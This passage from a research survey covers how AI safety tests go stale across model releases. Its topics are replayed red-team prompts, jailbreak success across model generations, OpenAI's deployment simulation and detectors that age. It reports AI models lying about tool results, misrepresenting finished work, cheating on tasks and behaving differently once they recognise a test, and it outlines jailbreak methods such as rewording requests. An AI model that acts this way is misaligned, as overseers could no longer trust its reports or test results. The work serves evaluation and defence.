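BERT scored zero on the round 1 questions because they were selected for fooling it. On the round 2 set, the older BERT beat the RoBERTa model that workers had written it to fool by almost ten points, although that RoBERTa was about four points better on MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill. Some of the difficulty carried over between models. RoBERTa got only 47.6% of the round 1 questions right, far below its 91% on MNLI, even though those questions weren't written to fool it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation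 Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also found that selecting questions a model gets wrong can distort the ranking of models, especially when a strong model does the filtering.

Such sets could age very quickly. The dataset SWAG fooled most models when it came out in 2018, but according to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), BERT "solved" it soon afterwards. *Dynabench* (2021) proposed a platform where people keep writing examples to fool current models. This keeps a test up to date, but each new example takes more work as the models improve. In Adversarial NLI, confirmed errors fell from 18% of the statements in round 1 to 8% in round 2, and the average time to produce one rose from 199 to 355 seconds.

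Developers also train on red-team prompts, and selecting those prompts against an earlier model may reduce their value for training too. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) had a model pick the examples it was least sure about for people to label, then tested whether those examples also helped a successor of a different type. In text classification, models trained on examples they had picked themselves beat models trained on the same number of random examples in 17 of 24 comparisons. Models trained on another model's picks did so in 20 of 48. No difference was as large as three points. On a second task, finding names in text, another model's picks were never worse than random ones. The benefit of selection often disappeared when the model changed, but the examples remained about as useful as random ones. These were small classifiers, and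 nobody seems to have run the same experiment on safety training for chat models.

### Why a successor passes an old set

New prompts of the same kind can show whether B is safer in general or has only learned to refuse the stored ones. If B has only learned the stored ones, the developer still has to find out how. The developer may have fine-tuned B on them, or they may have been in the web data used for pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text.

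In Adversarial NLI, training BERT on the round 1 data raised its accuracy by 44 points on held-out round 1 questions, but by less than four points on round 2 and half a point on round 3. Part of the 44-point gain is automatic, because BERT started at zero and almost any change to it would have raised its score. A developer that trains on part of an old prompt collection and tests on the rest could therefore see a large improvement that hardly extends to new attacks.

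Meta's red-teaming of *Llama 2* in 2023 tested models on both old and new prompts. Each new candidate model rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. But Meta had used data from those exercises in training, so this figure alone can't show general robustness. The testers also recorded how many new prompts per person-hour produced a violation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, a drop of 75%. If there were three rounds, that is about 37% per round, compared with 90% per version on the old prompts. Some of the improvement was real, but rerunning old prompts greatly overstated it. The hourly figure is imperfect too, because it also depends on the testers' skill.

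To tell fine-tuning from pretraining exposure, a developer can first search its own fine-tuning data. Pretraining can only have exposed B to prompts published before its pretraining data was collected, so the developer can then check whether B refuses published prompts more often than unpublished ones by the same testers. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, the canary, a unique string that the makers of a dataset plant in it before release. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the dataset. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues also suspect that training on a benchmark's format raises scores even when none of its questions were in the training data. In that case, new prompts in the old format would also inflate B's scores, and the developer should vary the format too. A model that recognises a familiar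 prompt as a test may also behave better than it would in use.

The evidence is mixed on how much exposure to public test sets affects results. *SoK* (2026) fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and found that they were still much easier to attack than the latest models. The newer models' advantage was 40.2% on HarmBench and 36.0% on a new dataset, only about a tenth smaller.

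*Intent Laundering* (2026) instead reworded existing requests, removing alarming words but keeping the meaning and details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench and from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench, another public set. The models' good scores evidently depended on the original wording. This doesn't prove that the models had seen those requests, because the paper also presents the rewording as an attack in its own right, and it might work just as well on unpublished requests. The two results are compatible if the new dataset in *SoK* is worded as bluntly as HarmBench.

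A difference in results between old and new prompts is evidence of exposure to the old ones only if the two sets match in style. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers that screen prompts and found accuracy up to 57.2 percentage points lower on newly written prompts than on public ones, but the new prompts were also subtler, which may explain part of the gap.

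### Old attacks on newer models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and ran the resulting 660 prompts on four Llama and eight GPT models. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within each family. But for methods that develop prompts against a particular model, the researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini and didn't repeat the process for the newer models, so the decline combines better safety training with the selection effect. Counting only complete answers as successes introduced a bias in the opposite direction, by making some small models look safe when they couldn't follow the more complicated prompts.

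Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, comes closer to separating the two causes. Mitra developed a new collection of attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models and then replayed each collection on the other three. A collection keeps the best attack found for each combination of method and type of harm, even if it failed, so the rates are well below 100% even on the intended target. An attack succeeded only if a judge model found that the response was harmful as well as not a refusal:

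| Target | Attacks developed against it | Attacks developed against other generations | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | within 1.4–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

The attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 could also have worked on Gemma 4. On both models, replayed attacks succeeded less often than undisguised requests. This comparison is rough because the undisguised requests had a different mix of topics and Mitra ran them only once, but it suggests that most of the effort put into an attack was specific to one generation.

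The measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. If every response that isn't a refusal counts, as in the first version of Mitra's paper, replayed attacks succeed 44–46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. Most of those responses contained nothing harmful, so these rates overstate how well old attacks last. The stricter labels are not fully reliable either. In an audit of 52 responses, a larger judge model confirmed 74% of the harmful labels.

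By contrast, *REPRO* (2026) suggests that attacks found on Grok-2 often succeed against Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation. The researchers didn't measure how often, and the success of an adapted attack doesn't show that the stored prompt would still work unchanged.

### Whether old attacks simply expire

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2 in every run, although three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. A larger study of Anthropic's models found a similar reversal. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks for 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models called the answer harmful. Adaptive attacks change in response to the target's replies, and one-shot attacks don't:

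| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive attacks | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot attacks | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust. Much of Fable 5's advantage against adaptive attacks came from returning nothing. It replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. The difference on one-shot attacks remains after excluding attempts that got no reply.

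Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacker model, some months later, which could explain part of the rise. That change can't easily explain why adaptive attacks on child safety succeeded about half as often as they had on Fable 5. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 reverses if the judging rule requires only one or two votes out of five. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

A prompt that has stopped working may work again on a later model. In Franco's study, one-shot attacks succeeded 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on the next release. Franco generated attacks for each model instead of replaying a stored set, so the study doesn't directly test whether old prompts recover. But if a developer had rerun its one-shot prompts from Opus 4.8 on Fable 5, almost none would have worked, and deleting them would have seemed sensible. Some of them might have worked again on the next release,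 and without them the developer would have had one less way to notice the regression.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing the same 726 prompts on two generations of four model families. Professional red-teamers wrote the prompts, and the paper doesn't mention filtering them by what worked on a particular model. The prompts succeeded more often against the newer model in two families (GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5), less often in Mistral's Pixtral family, and about as often in Alibaba's Qwen family. The size of these changes is uncertain because the changes stated in the paper don't match the success rates it reports, and the two generations may have been rated by partly different groups of people.

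Attacks that apply a fixed, published template look obsolete. They succeeded in 0.17% of Franco's roughly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. But Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1, where seeing them work again would have been most informative.

Old prompts often lose most of their effect on the next model, but the effect can return, and age alone doesn't predict when. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a paper on security flaws in model-written code, warns that comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed an intermediate decline in three model families.

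Newer models also have different weaknesses. Opus 4.8 gave in to 21.9% of attempts to get help developing software exploits, while both Fable models gave in to none. Fable 5.1's worst category was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. A collection of prompts that worked on Opus 4.8 would therefore contain many technical requests that the newer models refuse, and relatively few prompts from the category where Fable 5.1 is weakest.

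### Renewable prompt sets

Replacing a prompt set by hand takes more labor as models improve. Finding 5,000 working prompts would take about 2,800 person-hours at the first rate Meta recorded for Llama 2, and about 11,000 at the last.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this. The method starts with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Existing attack programs turn these into a large pool of candidate prompts, using four small open models. A selection step tries every candidate on all four models and, in its simplest version, keeps the 500 that work on the most models. A developer can renew the set by rerunning the process, adding any newer models or attack programs it has.

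People still have to choose the seed goals and the four models, supply the attack programs, and check that the automated judge's verdicts match human ones. The process doesn't generate new kinds of harmful request, so a renewed set contains the same 200 requests in different forms unless someone adds seed goals.

The prompts also worked well on models that had played no part in building the set. Average success on ten such models was 81.8%, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's own requests and 53.1% for 500 candidates picked at random from the same pool. Selecting prompts that work on several models added almost 29 points over random selection. The prompts were still chosen because models failed on them, but a prompt that works on four different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. When the researchers left both Llama models out of the four, success on the larger Llama 3.1 70B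 fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%.

Gemma 3 12B appears in both this study and Mitra's. It complied with 97.4% of the distilled prompts but with at most 6.7% of the attacks that Mitra developed against any one of the other Gemma generations. The two studies also used different attack methods and judges, so selection across several models explains only part of the gap.

The success rates behind the 81.8% average vary widely, and attacks on one model, Llama3-8B-RR, succeeded only 7.0% of the time. The average also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Franco's three-way comparison used two of Zhang and colleagues' attack methods, which succeeded less than 9% of the time on Anthropic's 2026 models. Franco's judging rule was stricter and the attacks had no selection step, but a developer still shouldn't expect a rate close to 81.8% on a current frontier model.

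Automatic renewal can also reproduce the original problem of attacks that work less well on other models. *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that operate phones, using a system that writes new tasks based on weaknesses it has observed. The 50 new tasks succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3.5-122B and between 36% and 82% of the time on nine other models.

### Comparing releases when the prompts change

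A developer that replaces its prompts can no longer compare B's score with the one it recorded for A. To test how much changing the prompts alters the ranking of models, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their set without any of the original prompts. The rank correlation was 0.822, so 41 of the 45 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Both sets used the same seed goals and the same four models, though, so this doesn't show that a set built next year would agree with one built today. A ranking also can't show whether models in general have become safer.

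Very effective prompts also make models harder to compare, because most models fail on them. The version of the set whose prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time reliably distinguished 71.1% of model pairs. A version that spread its prompts more evenly over the seed goals succeeded 73.3% of the time but distinguished 84.4% of pairs.

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that security benchmarks for AI agents should work like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as the threats do. They warn that datasets for detecting computer intrusions were widely used for over a decade, although they were obsolete within two years. Because results from a constantly changing test are hard to compare, they suggest keeping a stable set of tasks and adding a live set of recent ones. Similarly, MobileJailBench adds tasks only in new numbered releases, and each release keeps all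 the earlier tasks, so two models tested on the same release have faced the same tasks.

Statisticians connect an old basket of goods to a new one by pricing both in the same period. A developer could similarly connect an old set of red-team prompts to a new one by running the same model on both. Suppose model A fails on 30% of the old set, model B fails on 10% of the old set and 40% of the new one, and their successor C fails on 20% of the new one. C fails half as often as B on the new set, so its equivalent rate on the old set is 5%, which can be compared with A's 30%.

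The selection effect can make this calculation wrong. If testers collected the new prompts because they worked on B, B's 40% is too high. Suppose B's rate would have been 20% on prompts chosen in some other way, and C's rate would have stayed the same. Then C is no safer than B, and C's equivalent rate on the old set is 10%. The linking model should therefore be one that testers did not use to collect either set. It must also fail on some of the old prompts, because a rate of zero would give every later model an equivalent of zero.

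The developer also has to keep the same judge or rescore the old responses with the new one. Huang and colleagues tested published judging methods on 330 responses that people had already labelled. When one method ran on GPT-5.1, a newer and more capable model than the others they tried, it identified none of the successful attacks, so every release would have appeared safe.

A price index also needs weights, which come from what households buy. For red-team prompts, the weights would be how often people try each kind of attack on the deployed model. A collection of prompts written by testers doesn't contain those frequencies, so the developer would have to estimate them from real traffic.

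## Replaying old conversations to test a new model

Unlike a red-team set, a random sample of logged conversations reflects how often users send each kind of message. If one message in 2,000 to model A asked for help with a crime, about the same share of the sample will too. A's replies reveal little about how its successor, model B, would reply, but the developer can delete a reply and have B answer the same message.

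OpenAI published a large test of this idea in June 2026 under the name deployment simulation, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's current methods. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the previous model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
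3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions label each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader and instructions to the new model's real traffic, and compare.

Keeping the same grader prevents a change in grading from being mistaken for a change in the model. The new model writes every graded reply, so the developer doesn't need importance weights. Only the prefix, which contains the user's requests and the old model's earlier replies, can go stale.

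Suppose a user asked A about alcohol and a painkiller, got the curt warning, and wrote back, "Why not? I only had one glass." In the replay, B has to answer that complaint. In real use, B would have listed the risks in its first reply, and the user might never have complained. B also receives A's curt warning as its own earlier turn, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. If A made something up in the first reply, B may maintain it in the second. Prefixes that end at the user's first message don't have these problems.

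The method simulates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test was of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which succeeded GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from GPT-5.2 and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers then measured the real rates in about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. All the data came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

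The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March. After GPT-5.4 came out, it improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
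| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation's forecast came within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Over three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

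Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first, Challenging Prompts, is a test that OpenAI already reports in its system cards. It consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, so it has the same selection effect as a red-team set. It covers nine of the 20 categories.

Over the three releases, the real rate of one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and Challenging Prompts in two. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, meaning that it predicted no change. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test missed the rise in the real rate from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The two methods did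 about equally well on the 14 smaller changes, with the simulation right on eight and Challenging Prompts on nine.

Challenging Prompts did worse still when the researchers converted its scores into forecast rates, though they did this crudely, by fitting a line for each category through the scores and real rates of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation forecast 12.0. The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories, and also on average over all nine (p = 0.047). The researchers decline to call this a confirmation because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

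The second alternative, which takes no work, is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were right, so errors about common misbehaviour worsen it most. The simulation did worse on fabricated facts by almost exactly as much as it did better on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining deficit.

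The simulation did better than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This result overstates its advantage, because the researchers selected those categories by outcome, and the no-change assumption was by definition wrong by at least that factor in every one. In the other nine categories, where that assumption was nearly right, the simulation did better in only three. A developer can't know before release which group a category will fall into. However, developers run these tests to get warning of changes, which a forecast of no change can never provide.

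### Stale prefixes or a faulty simulation

The 21-fold miss could mean that GPT-5.2's conversations were a poor guide to GPT-5.4's. It could also mean that the simulated product didn't behave like the real one. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own and replayed that too, with GPT-5.4 again writing the replies. The error then splits into two factors:

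forecast / real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's prefixes / replay on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (replay on GPT-5.4's prefixes / real rate).

The first factor holds the model and the simulated setting fixed, so any difference comes from the prefixes. The second holds the model and the source of the prefixes fixed, so any difference comes from the setting. If old prefixes double a rate and a faulty setting halves it, the forecast will be correct only because the two errors cancel.

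The largest errors came mainly from the setting. The researchers calculate that with a perfect setting, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the setting must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was that it used a different sampling system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, and it has since corrected this.

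The 2.5 figure is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how stale logged conversations become. It covers one step between releases, 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and prefixes six to fifteen weeks older than the traffic they stood in for. It combines the effects of GPT-5.2's replies and of any change in what users asked, and nobody has reported the two separately. A developer could get some idea of each effect's size by repeating the comparison on first messages only, which contain no replies from the older model.

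Users had little reason to change their habits between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large jump in what a model can do. If B can manage a user's calendar and A couldn't, A's logs will contain hardly any requests to move a meeting, so replaying them won't show whether B cancels the wrong meeting.

Old prefixes can still reveal faults that the old model didn't have. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later used GPT-5.1 to replay earlier conversations, their automated search found it, so OpenAI could have found it before release. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure faults rarer than about one message in 200,000.

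### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Prefixes several weeks old worked fairly well. The next test used prefixes that were years old, from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's makers gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with those models' real traffic, which was one and a half to three years newer.

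The mean error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The average error was roughly 40% higher with conversations about two years older, which is a surprisingly small increase. But age isn't the only difference between the two sources. People who agreed to publish their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and the replies in the prefixes came from much weaker models. Both averages also include errors from the simulated setting, which would occur with prefixes of any age. The comparison is good evidence that old conversations keep some value, though it is weak evidence of how fast they lose it.

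Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied WildChat more closely. They replayed its conversations with five OpenAI models, adding o3 and GPT-5 to the other three, and tracked a different set of 19 categories. In this larger comparison, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations could not have contained anything like it.

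Sheahan and Carroll associate six of the categories with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps. These include lying about tools, promising to work in the background and misrepresenting finished work. Errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure must be an average dominated by a few cases. An error expressed as a factor can't be less than 1, so the average in the six categories was at least 37, yet only one prediction in 20 across all the categories was off by more than a factor of 11. WildChat was therefore probably a mediocre guide for most kinds of agent misbehaviour and most models, and useless for a few.

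This may be because the conversations gave a model little opportunity to lie about having finished a long task. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT. WildChat would presumably be an even worse stand-in for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where agent work is much more common.

Old prompts may preserve the ranking of models better than their rates of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. The WildChat test may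 measure something that also predicts serious misbehaviour, or ordinary failures, such as making things up, may account for both scores. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Changes within a single deployment

Williams and colleagues also tracked the rate of misbehaviour from week to week while one model was in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between deployments. The categories with the largest changes showed the opposite pattern. If this holds up, the week in which a developer collects its prefixes can matter as much as the model they came from, and only the large changes would be due to new releases.

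OpenAI changed its system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use. Some of the weekly variation may therefore come from changes in how the product answered rather than from the prefixes going stale. The analysis also leaves out GPT-5.4 because the available data didn't cover a comparable part of its deployment.

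Chance may account for a good deal of the rest. The researchers had about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from a period of nearly 14 weeks, or about 14,500 a week if they were spread evenly. At a rate of 5.6 per 100,000, the self-harm category would average less than one case a week. Two cases one week and none the next would look like an enormous change, even if the underlying rate had not changed. Chance matters much less for common faults like fabricated facts.

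The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period to widen coverage and even out seasonal effects. After this analysis, they suspected that the most recent traffic would have been better. That seems a sensible default, but they haven't reported forecasts from both kinds of sample.

### Replaying work that uses tools

An agent's log also contains old tool results. Suppose A edited one file to fix a bug and then ran the tests. If B edits a different file in the replay and runs the tests, the log has only the results for A's edit. Letting B work on live systems instead would be dangerous, because the harm that the developer hopes to forecast could happen during the replay.

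OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tool's response. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.5 take the last turn in about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a searchable store of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. The original session becomes less useful the further the new model departs from what the old one did.

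To check the realism, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% is chance. This is encouraging, though the simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, and the team had spent eight rounds tuning them against each other. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the misbehaviour rates matched the real ones just about within the margin of error.

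These replays still test only a single turn at the end of an existing session. OpenAI has argued elsewhere that a test for long-running agents should match real runs in length as well as content. A replay that starts from A's half-finished work can't show how B would have handled the whole task.

### Tests that a model recognises

A test can also lose its validity even if nothing in it is out of date. If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave differently from how it behaves with users. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It depends on the model as well as the test, so B may recognize a stored test as a test even if A did not.

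Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. First, they gave transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. Second, they looked for reasoning in which the model stated that someone was testing its alignment. Third, they looked for what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model. The traditional tests included two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own) and one for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored):

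| | Classified as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model recognised four tests of ability, in coding, mathematics and question answering, just as easily, at rates of 98.9% or more. Its reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

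Replayed traffic was almost the same as real traffic, which strongly supports the method. But the experiment tested GPT-5.2 on prefixes containing its own replies. A developer testing B would use prefixes containing A's replies, and B might detect that they don't sound like its own, which the experiment didn't test.

Newer models have tended to be better at spotting tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that only searched the models' output for such remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

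AISI's later report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes from the institute's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looks for this by reading a model's internal activity during audits. It found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the company's system card and objects that the card gives little idea of the effect's size or even its direction.

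A model may behave better or worse in tests than in real use. People usually worry that it will behave better when it knows it is being watched, and some experiments support them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models handled warnings and restrictions they ran into during agent tasks worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use.

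Hsu and Arnesen think the models were often wrong about what the test was for. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, a test can make a model look less safe than it is, and a developer comparing A with B could mistake a difference in the models' guesses about its purpose for a difference in safety.

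The effect can also change between neighbouring versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. It added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled the newer model's apparent advantage in honesty, from 23 to 46 percentage points. A developer that had tested Fable 5.1 and concluded that such cues hardly matter would have been wrong about the next release.

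## Classifiers that read text

A developer's text classifier may read the user's message, to stop a bad request before the model answers, or it may read the model's reply. Both kinds will run on B unchanged, but they go stale for different reasons.

If a developer replaces model A with model B overnight, users' first messages the next day are much the same as before, so a prompt classifier has almost nothing new to deal with. An output classifier, however, has to read a different model's writing in every conversation. If the developer then keeps B for six months, B's way of answering stays the same, but users find new things to ask for and attackers share new tricks, so prompts become harder to classify than outputs.

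Prompts also change more gradually than outputs, because a new attack usually has to spread from person to person, while a model release changes every reply at once. A prompt classifier's months of good performance are therefore weak evidence that an output classifier will keep working after a release. Nor does an output classifier's failure on B indicate that the prompt classifier needs retraining.

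### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how a jailbreak detector ages. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks, along with 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, all dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to tell the two apart using only the first month of data, then ran it unchanged on the other nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

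The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector wrongly flags. It must be very low because nearly all real prompts are harmless. With a million harmless prompts a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms, and 1% means 10,000. A threshold that allows more false positives also makes the detector's ageing harder to see. In the last month, the unchanged detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only 2.5% at 1%.

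Piet and colleagues tested a remedy: retraining the detector every week on its own labels. Over the whole period, this cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with a correct human label on every prompt did no better. The 4% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way because repeated runs of the unchanged detector varied widely, but the 0.3% hardly varied.

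Most of the traffic is simulated, although the attacks themselves are real. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Each template has a gap for a harmful request. The researchers drew ten templates for each day, favouring those whose vote counts were high or rising fast, and filled each gap with a different request. An average template appears about 40 times, and after the first time the detector mostly has to recognise the same template again. Real attackers reword their prompts, so these data probably make retraining look more effective than it is.

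The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. They left out attacks spread over several messages and attacks that a program had optimised. The figure of 5.5% after nine months would probably be too optimistic if attackers tested their prompts against the detector first.

### When a detector can label its own data

Each week the current detector labels all of that week's prompts. The researchers add these labeled prompts to the data from earlier weeks and train the next week's detector on all of it. Any jailbreak the detector misses is therefore labeled harmless in the training data.

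Whether this does harm depends on how many prompts the detector misses. Suppose a new template appears in 50 prompts. If the detector flags 45 of them, the new data contains 45 correct labels and five wrong ones, and the next detector will probably flag nearly all such prompts. If it flags only five, the new data contains 45 prompts wrongly labelled harmless, and the next detector may flag none.

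So the first detector has to be good, and Piet and colleagues checked what happens when it isn't. They started again with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, and retrained at different intervals. These are the shares of jailbreaks missed:

| | Never retrained | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
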